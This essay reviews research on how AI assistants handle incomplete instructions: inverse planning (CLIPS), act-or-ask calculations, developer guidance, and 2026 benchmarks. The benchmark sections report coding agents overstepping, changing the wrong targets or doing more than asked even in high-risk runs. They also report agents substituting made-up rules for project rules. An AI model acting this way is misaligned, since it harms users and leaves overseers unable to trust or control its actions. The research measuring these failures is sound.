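| She words the request for a literal assistant | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| She words it for the assistant in the row above | 1/5 | 0.83 |

The second assistant considers why the user chose these words. It assumes she has a literal assistant in mind, which would give her the annotated draft half the time if she used the short phrase and every time if she used the long one. It therefore expects her to use the short phrase half as often as the long one when she wants the annotated draft. The third assistant assumes she has the second assistant in mind. The short phrase would then get her the annotated draft only a quarter of the time, so the third assistant expects her to use it less.

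The situation can counteract this reasoning. If she is about to meet the auditors, she might be three times as likely to want the annotated draft as the clean one, even before she speaks. The second assistant would then give each draft a probability of 0.5.

The manager's goal also includes things she didn't mean to convey. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several reasons for leaving a detail out. She may have a number of copies in mind and think it obvious. She may have no preference yet, but discover one when she sees a single copy. She may trust the assistant's judgement, or she may not care.

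### Planning backwards from words and actions

In the printing example, somebody has to supply the probability of each phrase. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes a system, CLIPS, that calculates such probabilities from plans. Ordinary planning finds actions that achieve a given goal, while inverse planning starts with what somebody has done and looks for the goal that would make it sensible. CLIPS infers goals this way from words as well as actions.

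One of its test settings is a game in which a user wants one of four gems on a grid. Locked doors block the way to many of them, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors. Suppose the user takes a few steps and asks for "the red key" when the grid has three. CLIPS proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the gems she might want and treats them as equally likely.
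2. For each gem, it plans how she and the assistant could get it together. It assumes she mostly follows this plan, with a probability for each move proportional to exp(−β × expected cost). A higher β means fewer wasteful moves.
3. It works out what she might say if she had that plan in mind. It picks a few of the plan's important next actions at random and writes them as a formal command, such as handing over a particular key. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words she used.
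4. It multiplies each gem's probability by the probability of her moves and of her words.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems according to their probabilities.

If her steps fit the plan for the yellow gem twice as well as the plan for the blue one, and her words fit it three times as well, the odds for yellow are 6 to 1.

In step 4, CLIPS leaves out the assistant's own moves. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still would treat its inaction as part of the user's plan and conclude that she wanted a gem she could get without help.

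CLIPS needs little nested reasoning because the user it imagines plans for both players at once, as in the Imagined We model. This imagined user mentions important actions but doesn't compare phrases by considering how the assistant would interpret them. CLIPS therefore infers what plan would lead someone to give the instruction, but not why she said "the red key" instead of something more exact.

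### How well the system helped

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the game. They showed 100 people in the United States 15 problems each and asked them which gems the user might want and how the assistant should help.

| | Probability given to the real goal | Share of the chosen help that was right | Share of the right help that was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
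| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal assistant, choosing the most efficient way to comply | | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Words and actions together identified the goal much better than either alone. CLIPS's choices of help had a 0.96 correlation with people's average choices. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, received only the final frame of each scene, so its score is weak evidence about current systems.

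Some problems required more than choosing the right object. In one, the user asked for a single red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both. In another, she asked the assistant to unlock a red door when there were two. CLIPS could not infer whether she wanted the blue gem or the green one, so it unlocked the door that led to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested 25 problems in a simulated household. For example, a user who has put three plates on the table asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the user's real goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 when it used only her words.

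The other systems took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to finish the tasks. But the user in these trials was a program that followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes, which gave CLIPS an advantage it might not have with a real user. The goals were also few enough to list, unlike the things a manager might want from a report. And CLIPS can't ask questions, even when its best guess is poor.

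### Acting, asking and saying what was assumed

Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to one reading of a request and 0.2 to the other. Acting on the right reading is worth 1 to the user, and acting on the wrong one sets her back by *L*. Asking her a question settles which reading is right but takes *c* in time and attention.

- Acting on the likelier reading is worth 0.8 − 0.2*L* on average.
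- Asking first is worth 1 − *c*.

Asking is therefore better when 0.2(1 + *L*) is greater than *c*. The 1 is there because a mistake also deprives her of the benefit she would have had. If *c* is 0.3, the assistant should ask whenever *L* is above 0.5.

Printing the wrong draft wastes some paper. With *L* = 0.2, acting is worth 0.76 and asking 0.70, so the assistant should print. Emailing the wrong draft to the board is much worse. With *L* = 5, acting is worth −0.2, and the assistant should ask unless the chance of a mistake is below 5%. Asking is worth less if the manager has gone home and wants the work done by morning, because a question could delay everything by a night.

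A question resolves the uncertainty only if the user knows the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she does, and the assistant otherwise uses its best guess. The question then brings half the benefit while *c* stays at 0.3, so the threshold for *L* rises from 0.5 to 2. This matters most for preferences that people discover by seeing a result. Users with such preferences may learn more from a rough draft than from a list of questions.

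The assistant can also act and say what it assumed: "I've printed the clean draft. Tell me if you wanted the one with comments." Suppose *L* is 2, reading the note carries a loss of 0.05, and she notices a wrong assumption in time with probability 0.9. Correcting it then carries a loss of 0.5 and gets her what she wanted.

| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act without comment | 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 |
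| Ask first | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 |
| Act and state the assumption | 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2) − 0.05 = 0.80 |

Stating the assumption is best here, but only because she can reverse the action and probably reads the note. If she were less than 70% likely to notice the mistake in time, asking would be better. If the action were irreversible, she would only learn from the note what had gone wrong, and its value would fall to 0.35.

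An assistant can often make an action reversible by stopping just before the last step. It can write the email and leave it unsent, or move old files to another folder instead of deleting them. Before asking, it can also do the work that both readings require, or it can choose an action that suits both, as CLIPS did with the red doors. Printing both drafts uses a few sheets of paper, but the manager doesn't have to answer a question.

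All of these choices depend on the probabilities being about right. With *L* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3, an assistant that is 80% sure should act, because the expected benefit of asking is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, which is less than *c*. But if the assistant is overconfident and such guesses are right only 60% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.56, nearly twice *c*, and it should ask instead.

### When the user and the assistant see different things

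A user and an assistant often share much less information than the players in a reference game. The second assistant in the printing example became more confident because the manager hadn't said "annotated". But the manager may not know that there is a clean draft. If so, she would think "the budget report" was enough to identify the draft with comments, and she would use that phrase every time. The assistant could then infer nothing from the missing word, and the right probability would still be 0.5, not 0.75.

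The user may also see something the assistant can't, such as a page in her hand when she says "print this". CLIPS, by contrast, can interpret "this door" because the door and the user's position are both on the grid.

How the assistant should read an instruction also depends on what the user *believes* it can see. Suppose she doesn't say how many copies she wants, and the assistant can read her calendar, which lists eight people for the meeting. If she knows it can see the calendar, she probably expects it to print eight. If she thinks it can't, she would have given a number if she wanted more than one, so her silence suggests a single copy. The assistant has to know what she believes about its access, which is the kind of nested belief that caused trouble in the Roxy stories. It could settle this by telling her, before it prints, that it can see eight names in her calendar, which would make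 that fact common knowledge between them.

Users learn to word requests for a particular system. Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues of people using the image generator Midjourney. Over a series of attempts, their descriptions became longer and moved towards terms that the generator handled reliably, such as "4k". These users could adapt by trial and error, without any theory of how the system interpreted them. New and experienced users may mean different things by "4k", so an assistant that assumes every user has adapted will misread some of them.

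### Assuming that the user is teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer to assume that people are pedagogic, meaning they choose their behaviour to inform a robot, or literal, meaning they simply pursue their own goals.

In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass half the time, while a teacher always takes it to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks a ban is as likely as not, then sees the person keep to the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it now gives a ban a probability of 2/3. If it assumes she is a teacher, it is certain of a ban. When grass is allowed and the person is actually literal, a robot that assumes she is a teacher will be wrongly certain of a ban half the time. A robot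 that mistakes a teacher for a literal person is only less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff. The proof compares four pairs:

1. With a teacher, a robot that expects a teacher does at least as well as one that expects a literal person, because it has chosen the best response to her.
2. With a robot that expects a literal person, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because she has that robot in mind.
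3. With a literal person, a robot that expects one does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher.

So a robot that wrongly expects a teacher never does better than one that wrongly expects a literal person. The proof doesn't establish which mistake will be more common, so if nearly every user were a teacher, a robot that expects a teacher could still do better on average.

Milli and Dragan therefore used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people, who moved through a grid where tiles of each colour were either safe or cost them points. Some worked only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. As the proof predicts, wrongly expecting a teacher was a worse mistake than failing to expect one. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teachers did slightly worse than the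 one that didn't, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This was partly because people varied. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while that of the robot that used the literal model hardly changed. This variation didn't explain the whole result, so people must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

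Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help either. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can be better for predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want. However, the robot in the example treats two goals as equally likely when one accounts for six of the nine cases. The less accurate model does better because its error happens to offset this wrong prior. It would lose that advantage with the right prior, so developers may need to correct assumptions about goals as well as about behaviour.

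These experiments used movements, not instructions. A person may cross the grass without thinking of the robot, but she gives an instruction only to tell somebody what she wants, so teachers should be more common among people giving instructions. Most speakers in Franke and Degen's experiment did seem to consider what would work for a listener. Even so, users differ in how carefully they word a request, and a tired user may leave out a word that a careful one would include.

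Milli and Dragan's results support using what a user says and does as evidence of her goal, while being slow to draw conclusions from what she *didn't* say. They are not an argument for the literal assistant that CLIPS outperformed, because Milli and Dragan's "literal" robot still infers a goal from the way a person pursues it, much as CLIPS does.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

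Developers can't give an assistant the exact probabilities these calculations need. They write guidance that tells it what to consider and when to stop.

*Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, is Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. It asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what people want, and distinguishes several things to look for. Immediate desires are what the user is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while one who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want new content. Final goals are the user's reasons for asking. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs but not necessarily fix them. Background desiderata are standards the user might never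 think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language.

Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But some of the people who instruct Claude aren't there to answer. For example, an airline that builds a customer service tool might tell Claude never to discuss the weather. Claude should reason as a new employee would and suppose that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. To handle one gap in common ground, Anthropic tells Claude to assume by default that the customer may not be able to see the airline's instructions.

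OpenAI's guidance puts more weight on the consequences of a wrong guess. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, ask questions as appropriate, and control side effects. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that assistants carrying out tasks should fill in missing details themselves while taking care over effects in the real world. An August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Clarity about limits would also help users write requests, since they would know what the assistant can't see and therefore what they have to spell out.

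Both companies recommend a bounded heuristic, in which the assistant looks for one sensible reading of the user without calculating what she thinks the assistant thinks. They differ on when the assistant should ask a question. Anthropic's criterion, genuine ambiguity, depends on how likely the second reading is. OpenAI's criterion also depends on whether that reading would change what the assistant should do, and OpenAI's concern with side effects corresponds to *L*.

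Either consideration can mislead an assistant that applies it alone. An assistant may be 95% sure what a request to delete some files means, but it should still ask if a mistake would do 50 times as much harm as success would do good. When a user requests a chart and would be almost as happy with either of two equally likely colours, asking her to choose would only annoy her. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so the guidance isn't evidence of how well any model makes these judgements.

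### When a formal specification is better

A user could avoid much of this guesswork by writing her request in a formal language, such as a programming language, where every expression has one fixed meaning. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the new programming language is called "human". Some people in the industry expect better AI models to make formal languages unnecessary, but Wagner and colleagues argue that these languages will still be needed.

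Natural language is efficient because people can leave things out, but this advantage shrinks as they care about more details. Wagner and colleagues measure information in bits and compare two costs. A formal specification costs *H* + *R*, where *H* is the information needed to pick out one exact result and *R* is the formal language's own redundancy. A description in ordinary language costs at least σ + Δ. Here σ is how much information the task requires the result to share with what the user has in mind, and Δ is the extra cost of using a language made for talking about everything to describe a narrow subject. Ordinary language can therefore be shorter only when

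σ < *H* + *R* − Δ

Suppose *H* is 100 bits, *R* is 10 and Δ is 30. The formal specification always takes 110 bits, so the crossover is at σ = 80. A task that requires 50 bits might take only 80 in ordinary language, but one that requires 90 takes at least 120. A poem for a birthday card is far below the crossover, and a program that handles payments may be above it.

The theorem concerns the length of a single successful description. Wagner and colleagues accept that having to learn a formal language moves the crossover up, and that failed attempts in ordinary language move it down. To show how long a description can get, they calculate that picking out one image of 250 by 250 pixels from all possible ones would take about 300,000 characters, as many as a novel. But the image file needs just as many bits as the description. An artist who draws the picture saves effort because drawing is easier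 than typing.

People who expect formal languages to disappear say that today's problems are engineering problems. Wagner and colleagues reply that even a perfect model couldn't remove Δ, because Δ comes from the language. But their proof assumes that the user's description is the assistant's only evidence of the particular result she wants. An assistant that can read her files, calendar and earlier work has other evidence, so she can say less and still get what she wants.

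*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the objection, though it wasn't written in response to this argument. The study examined 100 records of people working with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

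Liu and colleagues' main example also shows a limit of formal specification. A shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments had already gone through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so even if she specified the retry precisely in a formal language, the program would still double-charge customers. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires.

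Writing in a formal language also makes people notice cases they hadn't considered. An owner who had to define what counts as a failed payment might have checked the records. The other 48% of the added requirements weren't in the project for an agent to find, so somebody still had to state them.

Wagner and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of language. The manager could type "Print the budget report", and the assistant could answer with a short form: clean draft, eight copies, double-sided. She would read the specification instead of writing it, and could see any wrong guess before the printer started. This works only for details somebody thought to put on the form. A form for the checkout would need a line about payments that had already gone through, and the agent would have reason to add one only if it had read the records.

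## How current AI assistants handle incomplete instructions

An assistant that handles "Print the budget report" well may use any of three abilities. It may fill a gap sensibly, for example by picking the latest draft. It may notice that the manager left something open, such as the number of copies. Or it may judge that a gap is serious enough to ask about. Researchers who tested AI models in 2026 found that one can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. Most of the models they tested already have successors, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

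### Two speakers with the same gaps

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a building game to test how models fill gaps in instructions. A speaker might tell the model to stack three blue blocks in front of some others, then to stack "two blocks" to the left of that tower. She doesn't specify a colour for the two blocks, but most people would assume blue.

The model plays with two speakers, who each give 20 instructions and leave out a colour or a number in 12 of them. Pia leaves a detail out only when the new stack should match the last one, whereas the stacks should match in only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After every turn, the model sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn how reliable each speaker's omissions are. In the first experiment, the model also rates its confidence from 1 to 4.

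| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the usual assumption with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Made the usual assumption with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Loss of confidence when the incomplete instruction came from Lisa | 0.6 points | 0.28 points | 0.1 points |

The results with Pia show that the models can fill gaps without being told how. The results with Lisa are harder to judge, because a model that stops assuming blue still doesn't know which colour she wants, and blue may well remain the best single guess. Claude's choices were therefore defensible, but its confidence should have fallen further. Human players' confidence fell more than any model's, and their choices split in a similar way. Some kept making the usual assumption with less confidence, and others began to vary their guesses.

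Filling a gap and cancelling the inference that filled it are separate skills. A model can fill the gap by following the usual pattern, since in most building instructions the next stack matches. To cancel the inference, it has to separate what Lisa said from what it added. When she says "two blocks", she still means two blocks, and only the colour is in doubt. The models seem to have made this distinction, because their confidence stayed high for both speakers' complete instructions. In Grice's account, speakers can cancel an implicature with a few words, such as "in fact, all of them". Lisa never does this, so the model has to infer from her record that her silence about colour means little.

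GPT-5.1's confidence also recovered quickly when Pia took over from Lisa, much as people's did, while Gemini's stayed low. The models had detected a difference between the speakers, but when Bila and colleagues asked them to compare the two, their answers wrongly explained it as Lisa leaving out more. These three models may be better than most, because Bila and colleagues dropped Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 after a pilot in which those two models' confidence never varied.

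### Doubting a guess without asking

In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction instead of rating their confidence. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns 20*p* − 10 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. So the model should ask whenever *p* is below 0.75.

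The usual assumption is always right for Pia but right only a third of the time for Lisa. A model that acted on this difference would always ask Lisa for clarification, never ask Pia, and earn 180 points on the 24 incomplete instructions. Always asking both would earn 120 points, and never asking either would earn 80.

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
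| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to the best policy. GPT-5.1's ratings showed the largest loss of confidence in Lisa, yet it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, regardless of who had left it. However, the ratings and the questions come from separate experiments, and asking for a rating may itself have prompted the models to consider their doubts.

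Bila and colleagues contrast this with people, who asked Lisa more questions than Pia even though nobody answered them. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because half of the participants asked nothing, and the other 40 asked Lisa only about two more questions than Pia on average (7.4 versus 5.5). Claude's difference was one question. People also had no points to lose by asking. Claude's difference could be chance, since the models played only four versions of the game, but the human figures don't show a large adjustment either.

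### Acting on the wrong target

A wrong block does no harm, but mistakes would matter more for the agents that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, appeared in July and covers 69 kinds of task in maintaining software systems (DevOps), such as deleting an old branch of a project or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly the user states the action, how exactly she names its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The system the agent works on and the correct action stay the same across all versions.

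The agents could run commands without asking for permission, and a program then checked what they had changed. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Each combination in the table below pairs a model with a harness, the software that lets the model run commands. The percentages are shares of all runs. In most of the runs not covered by these percentages, the agent stopped without asking a clear question.

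| Harness and model | Did the right thing and nothing more | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Agents overstepped in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek-v4 did the right thing most often and also overstepped most often, because it nearly always acted.

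Vague targets caused the most errors. The agents' actions were right in every respect 67.9% of the time when the user named the target exactly, but only 8.6% of the time when she used a phrase that fitted several things, such as "the old one". The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they still acted in 59.5% of the runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% when the target was exact. Missing information doesn't explain every error, since almost a third of the actions on exactly named targets also overstepped.

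The possible damage hardly affected how often agents acted. By the act-or-ask calculation, a more harmful mistake should make an agent readier to ask, yet agents acted in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that danger alone doesn't give an agent a definite question to ask, as an ambiguous target does, because it doesn't point to any missing fact. Their method may also have contributed, because only the wording became more alarming. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services in both conditions.

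Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in its maker's own harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think the maker's harness may make asking easier, and they recommend harnesses with a dedicated tool for questions. But the extra questions don't seem to have prevented mistakes. In the table, the model overstepped about equally often in both harnesses and did the right thing less often in its maker's. Some of its questions may have replaced correct actions, although the harnesses differ in other ways too.

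The benchmark is a severe test, because many organisations require a person to approve risky commands. Two of the three models were also small, inexpensive versions. Ji and colleagues recorded whether an agent ended by asking a question, so their results don't show how much an answer would have helped.

### Research reports that answer a different question

A report on the wrong question can look sound, which makes the mistake harder to spot than a wrongly deleted branch. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) examined deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. To find out what users leave out, Wen and colleagues collected questions that three junior researchers had to rephrase after an unsatisfactory answer. The researchers had most often omitted the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about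 the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks.

When all these details were removed, the reports scored 26% to 65% lower on how well they answered the original question, but the share of citations that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly. Checking the sources therefore wouldn't show a reader that the agent had misunderstood her.

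Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses to the most incomplete questions into three groups. The ranges cover the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

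The last column probably overstates the agents' failure to notice gaps, because a broad question isn't always an incomplete one. One original question was about the benefits and risks of using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But a user could sensibly want to know about bleeding in general, and nothing in the shorter question suggests an operation, so a careful librarian might have missed it too.

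Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption had lost more quality than reports in which the agent showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because agents recognise mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill. Stating an assumption is also useful because someone can correct it, as the manager can when an assistant tells her that it has printed the clean draft, but nobody could correct the agents in this experiment.

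### Gaps that the user can't fill

A shop owner wanted a module to retry failed payments but didn't know that most of them had already gone through, so asking her questions would not have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval from cases like hers. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, each with five requirements. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and often none. The agent can discover the rest from the project's records or by running experiments. It can also question a simulated user, but that user knows only what they have learned so far.

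Liu and colleagues tested eight leading models, including two from September 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The table shows how often some of them met all five requirements:

| | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, after up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
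| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |

The first-attempt success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points across all eight models. This measure is strict, since an agent can meet four requirements and still fail. The average share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points. The same models could usually do the work when given every requirement in writing, so lack of skill explains little of the drop.

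Some of the difference depends on how the model reads the instruction. Liu and colleagues told the models in one condition to treat the instruction as the complete specification and in another to treat it as evidence of what the project needed. The second prompt raised the share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. Asking for a written plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tried it on, because the models often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

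After a failed attempt, the simulated user described what had gone wrong, such as a customer paying twice. The leading models fixed between 37% and 59% of the reported problems in their next attempt, but met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the user mentioned them. They often corrected only the order in the complaint and didn't change the rule that had caused the problem.

An agent can also miss a gap after coming across evidence of it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs. In 21, the agent's own test had printed the violation, but the agent never acted on it in four attempts. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule in the project's records with one it had made up.

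### What a question is worth

Two other benchmarks give the agent a user who knows the missing information. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *LHAW* by taking long tasks from three existing collections and removing one or two pieces of information from each. They ran agents on the shortened versions to see whether the missing information mattered. They discarded versions that had become a different, complete task, which avoids the problem with the tonsillectomy question. The agents could then question a simulated user who had the original instruction.

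The next table shows how often the agents asked questions and how often they succeeded, meaning that at least one of three attempts was right. The tool tasks involve choosing and using outside services, and the repair tasks involve fixing faults in real software. The arrows show the change when agents could ask questions.

| Model | Asked on tool tasks | Success on tool tasks | Asked on repair tasks | Success on repair tasks |
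|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

(Pu and colleagues give 77% instead of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro in one place.) In a third set of tasks, from a simulated company, the option to ask added only 4 to 7 points.

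Models clearly did better on the tool tasks when they could ask questions, but the gains were not proportional to the number of questions they asked. GPT-5.2 asked the most and gained about half as much per question as the other models. On the repair tasks, GPT-5.2's questions raised its success rate by 22 points, while models that rarely asked gained little or nothing. How often a model asked also depended on the kind of task. Sonnet asked the user questions in 73% of its attempts at one kind of task and 11% at another.

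Success rates with questions stayed below the 100% that three of the models had achieved on the original tool tasks. Part of this gap is probably due to how the tasks were selected. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that those three models had already completed, so the 100% includes some lucky successes. The two models not used in the selection scored 87% and 93% on the same complete instructions.

Pu and colleagues also varied how busy the user was. In 300 attempts at the tool tasks, Sonnet asked 124 questions when the user was described as an executive who should not be disturbed, and 266 when she was described as sitting there waiting to help. Its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points with the busy user and by 25.6 with the waiting one. That is a gain of about 0.13 points per question with the busy user, but only about 0.06 for each of the 142 additional questions Sonnet asked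 the waiting one. This is what we would expect if the model saved its questions for the gaps that mattered most, and it did ask more often when the missing information was essential. Unlike the models in the building game, these models adjusted their questions to the user, but they were given a description of her in the prompt.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how well coding agents ask clarifying questions, but not whether they choose to ask, because all eleven agents were told to seek clarification. The agents received 2,250 programming tasks with a missing goal, a missing technical requirement or a vague word in place of a precise one. A script supplied the user's answers.

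GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.5 turns to reach each one. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% but took 1.9 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder, which often sent one question and waited for the answer before sending another, recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns. The average number of turns omits requirements that an agent's questions never covered, so it can mislead by itself. Aider, a coding tool that uses GPT-5, seems efficient at 1.6 turns but recovered only 40% of the requirements. OpenAI's Codex tool, also with GPT-5, recovered 75%, so the software around a model can affect its questions considerably.

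Li and colleagues found that vague words were harder for agents than missing information. Similarly, when Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it, agents often made a confident wrong guess, perhaps because the sentence still looked complete. People who shorten a request usually leave such phrases behind, so tests that only delete information may make gaps easier to notice than they are in ordinary use.

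The simulated users in these two studies may make questions look more valuable than they are in practice, because they know exactly what is missing, answer at once and never lose patience. The user in Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, can't supply the missing information because she doesn't know it. A real manager probably falls between the two. She may know how many copies she wants, have no opinion about which paper to use, and be wrong about which draft is the latest.

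### Learned habits and reasoning about the user

Most of these results don't require a model to reason in layers. A model could learn to assume that the next blocks have the same colour from a regularity in text. Bila and colleagues mention earlier models that learned this just by training on records of building games. Wen and colleagues traced the words in their agents' searches and found that when questions were less detailed, a larger share of the words came from neither the question nor the documents the agent retrieved. The agents apparently filled the gaps with what they learned in training.

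In TiGanEval, a model could reason about the shop owner's beliefs to any depth without discovering that the payments had gone through, because she didn't know this and the information was in the records. The benchmark tests inference from the situation rather than from the user's wording.

The experiment with Pia and Lisa comes closest to testing reasoning about speakers, since their instructions have the same kinds of gap and only their habits differ. But a model could pass by counting how often the usual assumption fails for each speaker. If it had failed for two of Lisa's three incomplete instructions, the model could become less confident in it without considering what she believed or expected. People could do the same, so a human-like result wouldn't prove that a model reasoned about Lisa's intentions.

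A test of layered reasoning would have to change only what the user could have said or what she believed. The test could use the two drafts of the budget report, with the manager knowing about both in one version and never having heard of the clean one in the other. An assistant that follows a habit would print the same draft in both versions, while one that reasoned about why she hadn't said "annotated" would be less sure which draft she wanted in the second and more likely to ask.
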